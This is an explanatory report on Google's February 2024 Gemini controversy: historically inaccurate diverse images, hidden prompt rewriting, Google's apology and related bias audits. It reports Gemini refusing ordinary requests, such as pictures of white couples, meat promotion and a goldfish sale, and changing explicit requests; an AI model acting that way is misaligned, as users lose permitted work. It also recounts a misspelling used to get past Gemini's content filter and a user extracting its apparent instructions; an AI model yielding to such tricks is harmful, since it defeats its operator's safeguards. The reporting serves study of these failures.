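# Gemini's historically inaccurate diverse images and Google's February 2024 pause

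## What Gemini produced in February 2024

Gemini is Google's chatbot, which can also generate images. In February 2024 it became notorious for pictures that showed people in historical roles as the wrong race or sex, including Black and Asian German soldiers in 1943, a Native American founding father of the United States, and a female pope. It also often refused requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, three weeks after adding the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and it began restoring that ability about six months later. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had overlooked cases where a range was inappropriate.

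### From a request to a picture

Gemini runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. As Tom's Guide explained in *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E — now Google Bard can generate images*, the pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that generates images from written descriptions. The language model processed what the user had typed and either answered in words or passed a description to Imagen 2. The chatbot displayed any resulting pictures under a sentence or two of text.

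A prompt is the text that a model receives and acts on. A system prompt is standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. Operators write these instructions in ordinary language, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). In prompt rewriting, a language model expands or changes the user's request before the image model receives it. Post-training covers everything developers do to shape a model's behaviour after its main training on large amounts of data. Fine-tuning, one part of post-training, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it computes with. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* lists four stages in order: pre-training, post-training, answering users' prompts, and human feedback.

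Developers can use any of these methods to make the people in generated pictures vary in race or gender. A user sees only the typed request and the finished picture, so a screenshot of a strange result does not show what description Imagen 2 received or which of the two models went wrong.

### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024. *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (Android Authority, 2024) reported that the feature was free in most countries. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

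Complaints increased in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and showed the results of requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman". Robertson's report for the technology site The Verge, *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, describes those results as overwhelmingly or exclusively people of colour. On 20 February another user posted the result of "Create an image of a pope", and the post received over 85,000 likes in a day, according to the reference site Know Your Meme. The most widely shared post came from an account called End Wokeness on 21 February, according to *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* (Wolfe, 2024). It showed founding fathers, Vikings and popes side by side, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, helped to spread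 it.

Google first replied that same day. In a statement on X, it conceded "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised immediate improvement, but called showing a wide range of people "generally a good thing" for a product used around the world. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, added that Google would keep varying people for open-ended requests and would tune the feature further for historical ones. Less than a day later, on the morning of Thursday 22 February, the company announced that it was pausing the generation of images of people. On 23 February a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), published a fuller apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which dates the launch to "three weeks ago".

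Google withdrew only the generation of people, though some headlines gave the impression that it had withdrawn the whole image tool. Users could still generate animals and other subjects, as Android Central pointed out in *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash*. Anyone who asked for a person got a notice that Google was working on the function and would announce its return, according to The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. The chatbot continued to answer in text as before.

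### Pictures that got history wrong

Of all the viral images, those of German soldiers have the best-documented request. A user who gave his name only as John L. first asked for a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini declined. He then typed "Generate an image of a 1943 German Solidier", and Gemini produced pictures. He misspelled the word deliberately to get around the filter that blocked Nazi imagery, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024). Econlib's *An AI Bot Hallucinating about DEI* (2024) describes a set of four such pictures: a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man, and a woman medic who might also belong to an ethnic minority.

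The misspelling helped get the request past Gemini's filter, but it probably did not cause the mixture of faces. The Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, could not independently verify the prompts behind the circulating soldier pictures. Robertson's report provides some of the missing evidence. On a desktop computer, she got only refusals when she asked for German soldiers and Nazi-era officials. A colleague using the mobile app asked for "a German soldier from 1943", correctly spelled, and received images of what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

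*Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (The Washington Post, 2024) describes the images in the End Wokeness post. "A portrait of a Founding Father of America" returned a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. "An image of a Viking" returned a non-white man and a Black woman, and "An image of a pope" returned an Indian woman and a Black man. Journalists soon got similar results. *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash* (Thorbecke and Duffy, 2024) reports that CNN asked for a pope on 21 February and received a man and a woman, neither white. Engadget's requests for "America's founding fathers" and "Popes throughout the ages" also returned people of colour, according to its article *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

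Asking Gemini for historical accuracy did not reliably help. Ars Technica published images generated from the prompt "Paint me a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and described the kings as having "unlikely nationalities". When Engadget asked Gemini to make its popes historically accurate, Engadget got no image.

Robertson got inaccurate images without trying to trick Gemini. She asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", and Gemini returned results it called "diverse", which appeared to show three women of colour and an Asian American man. The first woman to serve in the Senate, who was white, did so in 1922. Robertson objected that such pictures hide the discrimination that kept women and people of colour out of the Senate, which is a more serious complaint than a mistake about costume or date.

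But her request for "the Founding Fathers" returned group scenes of almost exclusively white men on 21 February, the same day the viral post showed the opposite. It is unclear from the published record why the results differed. The plural may have led the models towards famous group paintings, Google may already have begun to change something, or the difference may be chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same words.

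The examples are also wrong to different degrees. The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. This is a weak defence of the Viking images, because showing that a Black Viking was possible doesn't make one a sensible response to a prompt that gives no other details. The prompt "an American woman", one of those that started the controversy, involves no historical fact, and the dispute there is about how a few invented portraits should represent a mixed population. The clearest errors concern groups whose members are documented, such as the founders and the nineteenth-century Senate.

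### Refusals and substitutions

Users found the refusals by sending pairs of requests that differed only in the group they named, which is a better test than a single odd picture. In one series reported by Engadget, users asked Gemini to "generate a glamour shot" of a couple and changed only the ethnicity or nationality. Gemini produced pictures of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples, but answered the request for a white couple with a message about the risk of "perpetuating harmful stereotypes and biases". The New York Times also reported that Gemini produced images of Chinese and Black couples but not white ones.

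Fox Business, in *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, collected screenshots of other paired prompts with similar results. Gemini drew a Black family but declined to draw a white one, and it drew a Black scientist and a Hispanic scientist but not a white one. Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" or "European" made no difference.

The wording of the refusals is an unreliable guide to how the system worked. In the screenshots that The New York Times saw, Gemini's message was that it could not make pictures of people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". Such a rule would also have ruled out the Chinese couple. A language model generates an explanation for a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, so the explanation may not match the instruction or training that caused the refusal.

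The pattern was also not perfectly regular. When the Daily Dot asked for a white person and then for a Black person, Gemini declined both. Fox's reporters, who repeated their requests several times, were also refused "a Black person", but Gemini offered to show images celebrating the achievements of Black people instead, and then supplied pictures of Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and others. It made no such offer for white people, and when the reporters asked for images celebrating white people's achievements, it replied that it was "hesitant". It fulfilled requests about Native Americans and Asians. Since the results were pictures of named public figures, and Google had tuned the image feature to avoid depicting real people, they were probably existing photographs and not generated by Imagen 2. If so, Fox's test measured the language model's tendency to refuse requests more than it measured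 image generation.

Gemini also accepted some requests but changed them. When CNN asked for a "white farmer in the South", Gemini returned pictures of farmers under text describing "a variety of genders and ethnicities". Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions complaints that requests for straight couples had returned gay ones. This is arguably worse for a user than a refusal, because the system has overridden an explicit instruction.

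Gemini did produce some pictures of white people, so the popular charge that it could not draw them was too strong. When CNN asked for "an Irish grandma in a pub in Dublin", Gemini returned cheerful elderly white women with beer and soda bread. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter got white people when asking for a teacher, an engineer, an influencer, a gay couple, and a good-looking man and woman. The tests support a narrower but still damaging criticism, that requests naming white people often failed where the same requests for another group succeeded.

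The failures certainly happened, since several newsrooms reproduced them separately and Google admitted them, but how often they happened is unknown. Users posted the most absurd results, and one much-shared post presented the exercise as a "new game". The newsrooms tried only a few requests each, mostly ones already in dispute. Measuring a rate would have required running a fixed list of ordinary and historical requests many times each and counting every result. Nobody took such a systematic sample before 22 February, and after the pause that version could no longer be tested. The Washington Post wrote at the time that it was "unclear how widespread the issue actually was", and it is still unclear.

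### Answers in text

After Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, attention shifted to its written answers. These did not pass through Imagen 2, so a fault in image generation alone could not explain them.

The most notorious answer compared Elon Musk with Hitler. After someone else had posted it, the polling analyst Nate Silver checked it by asking Gemini, "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" He reported that he had replicated the answer in a message of 25 February, which the newsletter Stratechery reproduced. According to NDTV's *Gemini AI's stance on Elon Musk and Hitler shocks internet*, the reply opened with the claim that it was "not possible to say". Kleinman, in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, quotes another version, in which there was "no right or wrong answer".

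Musk shared a screenshot of the question "Who has done more harm: libertarians or Stalin?" Gemini had answered that it was "difficult to say definitively" and that both had had negative consequences. By the time NPR published *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, Gemini answered the same question by saying that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths. NPR took this as a sign that Google had fixed the answer.

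Kleinman also reports that Gemini was asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, if nothing else could prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered "never", and Jenner replied publicly that she would not mind. Stratechery also lists as failures Gemini's refusals to help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish.

Most of these were trick questions, and the people who asked them published only the answers that failed. The Hitler and Stalin replies look like a stock evasion meant for contested comparisons, but nobody contests these. Stratechery may be right that its examples show a consistent political viewpoint, but a list of failures gathered by critics is poor evidence for that. A fair test would ask matching questions from both sides. Google did not dispute that the text had gone wrong. In a memo of 27 February,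 which Semafor published in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote of "problematic text and image responses".

Gemini did commit itself in the answer that brought the most direct consequences from a government. A user in India asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It cited grounds for the accusation, including his party's Hindu nationalist ideology and its use of violence against religious minorities. The complaint was about unequal treatment as much as content, because similar questions about other leaders had reportedly received no clear answer. The Reuters Institute names those leaders as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping,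 while PTI, in *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi*, names Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

On 23 February, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for information technology, said the answer directly violated the country's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal code. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar answered that this did not exempt a platform from the law.

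In March, with a national election due to begin on 19 April, the Indian government issued an advisory to AI companies. The Internet Governance Project connects it to the Modi answer in *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). The advisory warned platforms not to let their systems permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the election, and required them to report what they had done. The government also demanded that developers get its "explicit permission" before offering AI models still under test to Indian users, which alarmed Indian start-ups. Within weeks of the incident, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

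## What Google and insiders said about the cause

### Google's statements

Raghavan gave Google's fullest explanation in his apology of 23 February, where he named two faults. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, would return a range of people. This tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

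Raghavan also said that Gemini should produce an accurate picture when a user asks for a specific type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting. By that standard, Gemini's images of Black founding fathers and its refusals to depict white couples were both errors, and he denied that Google had wanted either.

Two days earlier, Jack Krawczyk had made much the same distinction between open-ended and historical requests in the statement that Ars Technica reproduced. He wrote that Google designs image generation "to reflect our global user base". The variety was therefore deliberate, but on Google's account, applying it to historical subjects was an oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took the same position at a trade fair in Barcelona, describing a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too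 bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

In a memo of 27 February, which Semafor printed in full, Sundar Pichai focused on remedies and said little about the cause. He promised employees structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, technical recommendations, and "robust evals and red-teaming". Evals score a system's answers to a fixed set of test requests, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

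Those promises imply that Google had tested too little, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said so on 2 March at AGI House in San Francisco. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as saying Google had "definitely messed up" the image generation, "mostly due to not thorough testing". Google had admitted to a deliberate setting behind the pictures, but Brin said it did not know why its text model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. He added that deep testing of any rival's text model would also turn up answers that seem far left.

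Brin also said that Gemini should by then be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He did not say how many cases there were or how they were scored. If they were mostly requests that had already gone viral, the figure is weak evidence of how Gemini would handle others.

### What Google left out

Poor testing can explain why nobody stopped the launch, but not what caused the feature to produce these images. The Associated Press called Raghavan's post a "partial explanation". He wrote that "we tuned" the feature but did not say which component was tuned, which could have been the language model, a prompt-rewriting step or Imagen 2. He also did not describe the method or name any person or team that had approved it. Google declined to answer questions from The Washington Post.

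The word "tuned" can mean fine-tuning a model or rewording the instructions it receives. Semafor's Reed Albergotti conflated the two, blaming "technical errors in the fine-tuning" and, in the next sentence, "software guardrails that sit atop the model".

"Over time" is also puzzling, because the feature had been public for three weeks and a model's weights do not change on their own. Either Google had updated something after the launch, or Raghavan was referring to the months of development before it. His reminder that all language models hallucinate, meaning that they sometimes produce false statements, fits this case badly, because Google had set out to get a range of people and Gemini produced one.

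The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, calling Google's explanation "highly disingenuous" in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, chiefly because it did not address why Google had not noticed how far things had gone. Brin's later admission about testing answered part of this objection. Mowshowitz also disputed Google's appeal to its worldwide audience, because Gemini had access to his location and could have used it to decide whom to show.

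### Signs of a hidden instruction

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team who was then at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested two possible explanations to The Washington Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests without showing the user, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been ranking the generated pictures by skin tone. In her example, Gemini would generate ten pictures, rank those with darker-skinned people higher and display only the top four.

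Ranking is the weaker explanation for the historical errors because it can only choose among images that have already been generated. If Imagen 2 had responded to "a 1943 German soldier" with ten white men, reordering them could not have put an Asian woman among the four images shown, but adding terms to the prompt could have.

There was also some direct evidence that Gemini added terms to users' requests. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that about two weeks before the scandal, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, examined the modified requests and found that they explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. He thought Google was overcompensating for a bias in its training data.

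During the controversy, a user on X posted text that Gemini had produced when asked about its own instructions. The text was an instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities for pictures of people when the user had not specified them, so that all groups would be represented equally. Ars Technica judged the user's claim consistent with how system prompts work, and gave "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of terms Gemini seemed to insert.

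The Guardian cautioned that Gemini might have invented the text. This is a serious possibility, as it is for Gemini's explanations of its refusals, especially since people had been writing about a similar practice at OpenAI since 2022. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* points out that Google did not confirm the instructions. But Gostev's observation was of the rewritten requests themselves, and it came before the scandal. The exact wording of the instructions remains doubtful, but there is much better evidence that some rewriting step existed.

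### The rewriting model that insiders described

The most detailed account of that step comes from anonymous Google employees, in Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published on his news site Pirate Wires. In this account, the chat model detected that a user wanted a picture and passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. For "show me an auto mechanic", the smaller model would send the image model several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Safety checks screened both the descriptions and the finished pictures for things such as self-harm, children and real people.

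Solana writes that Google trained the rewriter with LoRA on examples that another model had generated from a several-page "preamble" on diversity.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a language model with fewer computing resources. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. With LoRA, developers leave an original matrix W unchanged and add the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

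If the account is right, "tuning" and "hidden instruction" describe different stages of the same process. Someone writes a rule, and a large model applies it to rewrite thousands of sample requests. Developers then train a smaller model on the pairs of original and rewritten requests until it produces similar rewrites without seeing the rule. It would then be true both that Google had tuned the feature and that a written policy on diversity was shaping users' requests without users seeing it.

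The method also affects how easily a company can correct a mistake. Developers can edit a system prompt within minutes, but they have to produce new examples and retrain the model to remove a rule it learned from examples.

The account does not fully fit the text published on X. A rewriter trained this way needs no written rule when it runs, so it would have none to repeat. Perhaps the chat model also had its own short instruction, or perhaps Gemini did make the text up.

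Solana's article calls for caution because he is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, quotes no technical document, and relies on a single outlet's anonymous sources. His description is also imprecise in places. He refers to three models "all kind of designed for adding diversity", but by his own account the first is the ordinary chat model and the third only generated training examples. Still, the design he describes is conventional, and OpenAI had tested something very close to it.

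His more damaging claim is that the team knew before the launch about what insiders called "overdiversification". This seems to conflict with Brin's explanation, because if testers had found the problem and managers launched anyway, the decision was more at fault than the testing. Both accounts could be true if staff had noticed too much diversity in ordinary images but had never tested prompts for popes or German soldiers. Only records from before the launch could show what staff knew.

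Other insiders said little about the mechanism. Former employees blamed the company's culture in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, suspected a lack of time and resources. He told Platformer (*Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*) that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the problem was solvable with a lot of work. Willner was judging Google from outside, but he had experience of the same problem at OpenAI.

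### Earlier rewriting at OpenAI

OpenAI had started altering requests in its image generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022. In its announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI said it applied the technique when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That figure measures only variety, so a historically inaccurate picture, such as one of a female pope, would also have raised it.

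The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes a test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 returned a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK", which suggests that the system had added the word to the end of his prompt and the image model had treated it as the sign's text. A spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI modified "underspecified" requests, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

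With the next version, OpenAI gave the rewriting job to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones, partly to make pictures more interesting and partly to vary the people in them. OpenAI compared several designs and scored how well the rewritten requests matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores mean something only relative to one another:

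| System prompt | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After tuning | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The highest-scoring design used a smaller, fine-tuned model as the second rewriter, much like the design that Solana's sources attribute to Google. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because it was simpler and faster. It described this choice as "just tuning the system prompt", so "tuning" could mean editing written instructions, at least at OpenAI.

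OpenAI also warned in 2023, in general terms, that rewriting a request could change its meaning. In one case, ChatGPT added two human onlookers, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, to a request about tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes. It had applied a rule about people to a scene that had no people.

The trigger could also depend on small differences in wording. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and read the expanded requests. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but the expanded version of "rich people" did not mention diversity. If Gemini's rewriter was similarly sensitive, that might explain why "a portrait of a Founding Father" and "the Founding Fathers" gave such different results on the same day.

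Ars Technica, which had tested Meta's image generator in December 2023, said it seemed to use a comparable rule. The basic technique was therefore common in the industry by the time Google launched its version. OpenAI had already spent a year and a half refining its own version, which Ars Technica thought mostly avoided Gemini's errors.

### The German soldier, step by step

This reconstruction assumes that Gemini had a rewriting step and that the step added a race and gender wherever a request left them out. Google has confirmed neither assumption, and the descriptions in the third step are invented for illustration.

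1. A user types "a 1943 German soldier". The chat model recognises a request for a picture and passes it on for rewriting.
2. The rewriter looks for a stated race or gender and finds none. "German" is a nationality and "1943" is a date, so the rule applies.
3. The rewriter produces several descriptions, such as "a white man in German army uniform, 1943", "a Black man in German army uniform, 1943" and "an Asian woman in German army uniform, 1943".
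4. Imagen 2 generates a picture from each description. "Asian woman" is now an explicit part of what it has to depict, so it has no reason to fall back on the soldiers in its training data.
5. Gemini displays the pictures under the user's original words, and the user never sees the additions.

Every component does its job here, and the result is still wrong, because the rule tests for the wrong thing. It checks whether the words of the request state a race. It should also check whether the facts behind the words already settle the matter, as they very nearly do for a German soldier in 1943. Three requests show the difference:

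| Request | Does it state a race? | Do the facts settle it? | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | No | No | Adds a range | As Google intended |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Yes | Not needed | Adds nothing | As Google intended |
| A 1943 German soldier | No | Almost entirely | Adds a range | Wrong |

The first two requests are close to the examples that Raghavan and Krawczyk chose, and a team that tested only requests like these would have seen no problem. Ars Technica suggested telling the system not to add variety when a request involves a historical subject. That would help, but the rewriter would have to recognise every historical subject, including those without a date, such as "a pope".

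Adobe's alternative has the same weakness. As McKay describes it, Adobe's generator chose ethnicities common in the region given in the user's profile unless the request named one. This would suit a request for a dog walker, but a user in Seoul who asked for a German soldier might get one who looks Korean, because that request names no ethnicity either.

The stated rule also doesn't explain some of Gemini's recorded errors. CNN's request for a "white farmer in the South" specified a race, and Gemini still returned a mixture. A strictly applied rule would have left that request unchanged, but a language model doesn't apply rules as strictly as ordinary program code does. If nearly all of its training examples added variety, it could learn to add variety almost everywhere. A model following a written instruction can also overdo it, as the potato kings show, so it isn't possible to tell from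 the farmer images which method Google used.

### Why the refusals need a second fault

Gemini's refusals to draw white people probably did not come from the rewriting of requests, though Platformer attributed them to it. "A white couple" already states a race, so a rule that adds race when none is stated would not change the request, and adding words to a request does not in itself cause a refusal. The safety checks that Solana's sources listed did not include anything about white people either.

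The refusals fit the second fault Raghavan described, that the model had become too ready to treat harmless requests as sensitive. This fault was most likely in the chat model, which could refuse a request before any description reached Imagen 2. On 23 February the Associated Press found signs that the caution extended well beyond race. Gemini declined to generate images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, and in one case it cited the risk of "trivialization of sensitive topics". Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people the day before, which may have contributed, but the quoted message was about sensitivity, not the pause.

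General caution still does not explain the pattern that angered users most, since Gemini did draw the Chinese couple. Something must have made the word "white" more likely to trigger a refusal. Developers may have trained the model to refuse racist requests using many examples that asked for white people only, so that it learned to react to the word more than to the intention, but this is conjecture. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", but he did not explain why it had refused requests for one group more often than for others.

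## What audits and experiments show about bias and overcorrection

Text-to-image models tend to show a narrow range of people when a prompt doesn't specify race or gender. Researchers had measured this tendency in rival models before Gemini's launch, and Google tuned Gemini to counter it. After the pause, other researchers tested how attempts to correct the tendency affect historical images. None of these studies tested Gemini's image feature as it was in February 2024, so they provide evidence about it only by comparison.

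### The bias that the tuning addressed

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested Stable Diffusion, a model whose components are public. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt, which began "A photo of the face of" and ended with a trait or an occupation. To label the faces, they used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers. They took photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender, averaged the numbers for each group, and gave each generated face the label of the closest average.

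By this method, 99% of the software developers in the images were white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. All the flight attendants in the images were women, although women were only a slight majority in the actual job. Stable Diffusion was therefore exaggerating real imbalances. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because the method allowed only three racial labels (white, Black and Asian) and relied on CLIP, which is itself part of Stable Diffusion. But labelling errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 43 percentage points.

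Rewording the prompt helped only sometimes. Adding "from diverse cultures" produced a wider range of people for software developers but not for "terrorist", and most pictures for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin. OpenAI's DALL·E, which already had measures against bias, produced a range of skin tones for occupations. But when Bianchi and colleagues asked it for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed the visibly disabled people listening to someone else. The team suspected that OpenAI had concentrated on occupations because researchers had studied those most.

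A larger audit, *Stable Bias*, followed in 2023. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with DALL·E 2, using 146 professions from American labour statistics. The audit covered more than 96,000 pictures in all. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, later suggested how Google might have been altering Gemini's pictures.

To avoid assigning a race to people who do not exist, Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. They then checked which cluster each picture of a worker most resembled. About 40% of the worker pictures fell into a single cluster, made up mostly of pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unstated gender.

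They also grouped the professions into fifths by their share of Black workers. In the top fifth, an average of 22.1% of American workers were Black. The clusters associated with Black people accounted for 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 16.1% from version 2, but only 4.5% from DALL·E 2. In the professions with the most women, 86.8% of workers were women, while the clusters associated with women accounted for 83.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 78.3% from version 2 and 56.3% from DALL·E 2.

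DALL·E 2's poor result is surprising because OpenAI had announced its technique for varying the people shown in July 2022, and Bianchi and colleagues had seen variety in its images of workers. Luccioni and colleagues used DALL·E 2 through its developer interface and warned that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering or filtering their prompts. OpenAI may have applied the technique on its website but not in the developer interface. An audit of a closed product measures the whole system through one access route on certain days, and it cannot isolate the image model.

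These audits show that Google had a real problem to solve. Neither tested Imagen 2, so they do not establish how biased it was or how strong a correction it needed. They also used present-day jobs and traits, for which a range of people is usually reasonable, so a developer who tuned a system on such prompts would not learn how it depicts historical groups such as the founding fathers.

### What diversity prompts do to historical pictures

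The closest thing to a direct test of Gemini's failure came a few months after the pause. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied diversity interventions, which are instructions or tuning steps meant to make generated people vary in race or gender. They measured how such instructions affect demographic factuality, meaning how well the race and gender of the people in a picture match those of the real people in the event. They wanted to include Gemini but could not, because Google had switched off its generation of images of people.

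The DoFaiR test set has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry pairs a historical event with a group that took part in it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and groups, then used passages retrieved from Wikipedia to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

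Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures showing the faces of each group. They repeated the requests, either asking for people "from diverse racial groups" or suggesting that anyone could hold the role whatever their skin colour. The program FairFace found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

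One of their measures scores the set of groups shown. For each of the seven, it asks whether the picture and the historical record agree that the group was present or absent:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

Suppose the record has only white men at an event, and the picture shows a white man, a Black man and an East Asian man. The picture correctly includes one group and leaves out four, but wrongly includes two, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A picture showing only Black men would also score 71%, because it wrongly leaves out one group and wrongly includes another. Some pictures with glaring errors can therefore score fairly high, so a score in the sixties is worse than it sounds.

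For DALL·E 3, the average scores on race were:

| What the prompt added | With "diverse racial groups" | With "whatever their skin colour" |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Diversity instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Diversity instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Diversity instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

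DALL·E 3's accuracy was 64.9% without a diversity instruction, and adding either instruction lowered it by about eight percentage points. The average picture then had about three of the seven groups wrong, up from about two and a half. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.6% with one instruction and 60.8% with the other.

The effect varied considerably from case to case. With the instructions, 54.7% of the race cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those also became less accurate. Roughly a third of the race cases therefore showed the trade-off, while many others became more diverse without losing accuracy or changed little.

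DALL·E 3 scored poorly, at 64.9%, even without instructions to add diversity. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have contributed, since the pictures already showed more racial groups than the historical record supported. But Stable Diffusion's score without those instructions was almost the same. FairFace's errors and the labelling errors found in the human check probably lowered all the scores.

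The retrieved facts more than made up for the damage to DALL·E 3's results. In this "fact-augmented intervention", a language model reads the relevant passages and adds their information about race and gender to the prompt. The test was favourable, however, because Wan and colleagues retrieved the facts with the same kind of Wikipedia search that had produced the answer key, so both drew on much the same material. Even then, nearly a third of the judgements about groups were wrong.

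Asking the language model to reason step by step did not always prevent errors. In one of the gender cases, its reasoning correctly stated that only men had taken part, then described how to change that fact to satisfy the diversity instruction, because nothing in the prompt gave historical accuracy priority.

DoFaiR found that adding a general request for diversity to an otherwise ordinary historical prompt was enough to make another company's system less accurate, which makes the suspected cause of Gemini's errors more credible. But it can't show that Google added such a request, and the size of the effect can't be applied to Gemini. The rewriter that Solana's sources described put a particular ethnicity into each description, which is a more forceful instruction than a phrase about diverse groups. DoFaiR's prompts also name specific events, which give a fact-finding step much more to search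 for than "a pope" or "a Viking" would.

### When groups should be treated differently

The same confusion occurs in text. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) open with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis and add their own example, in which Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it. For instance, American law subjects men but not women to a military draft.

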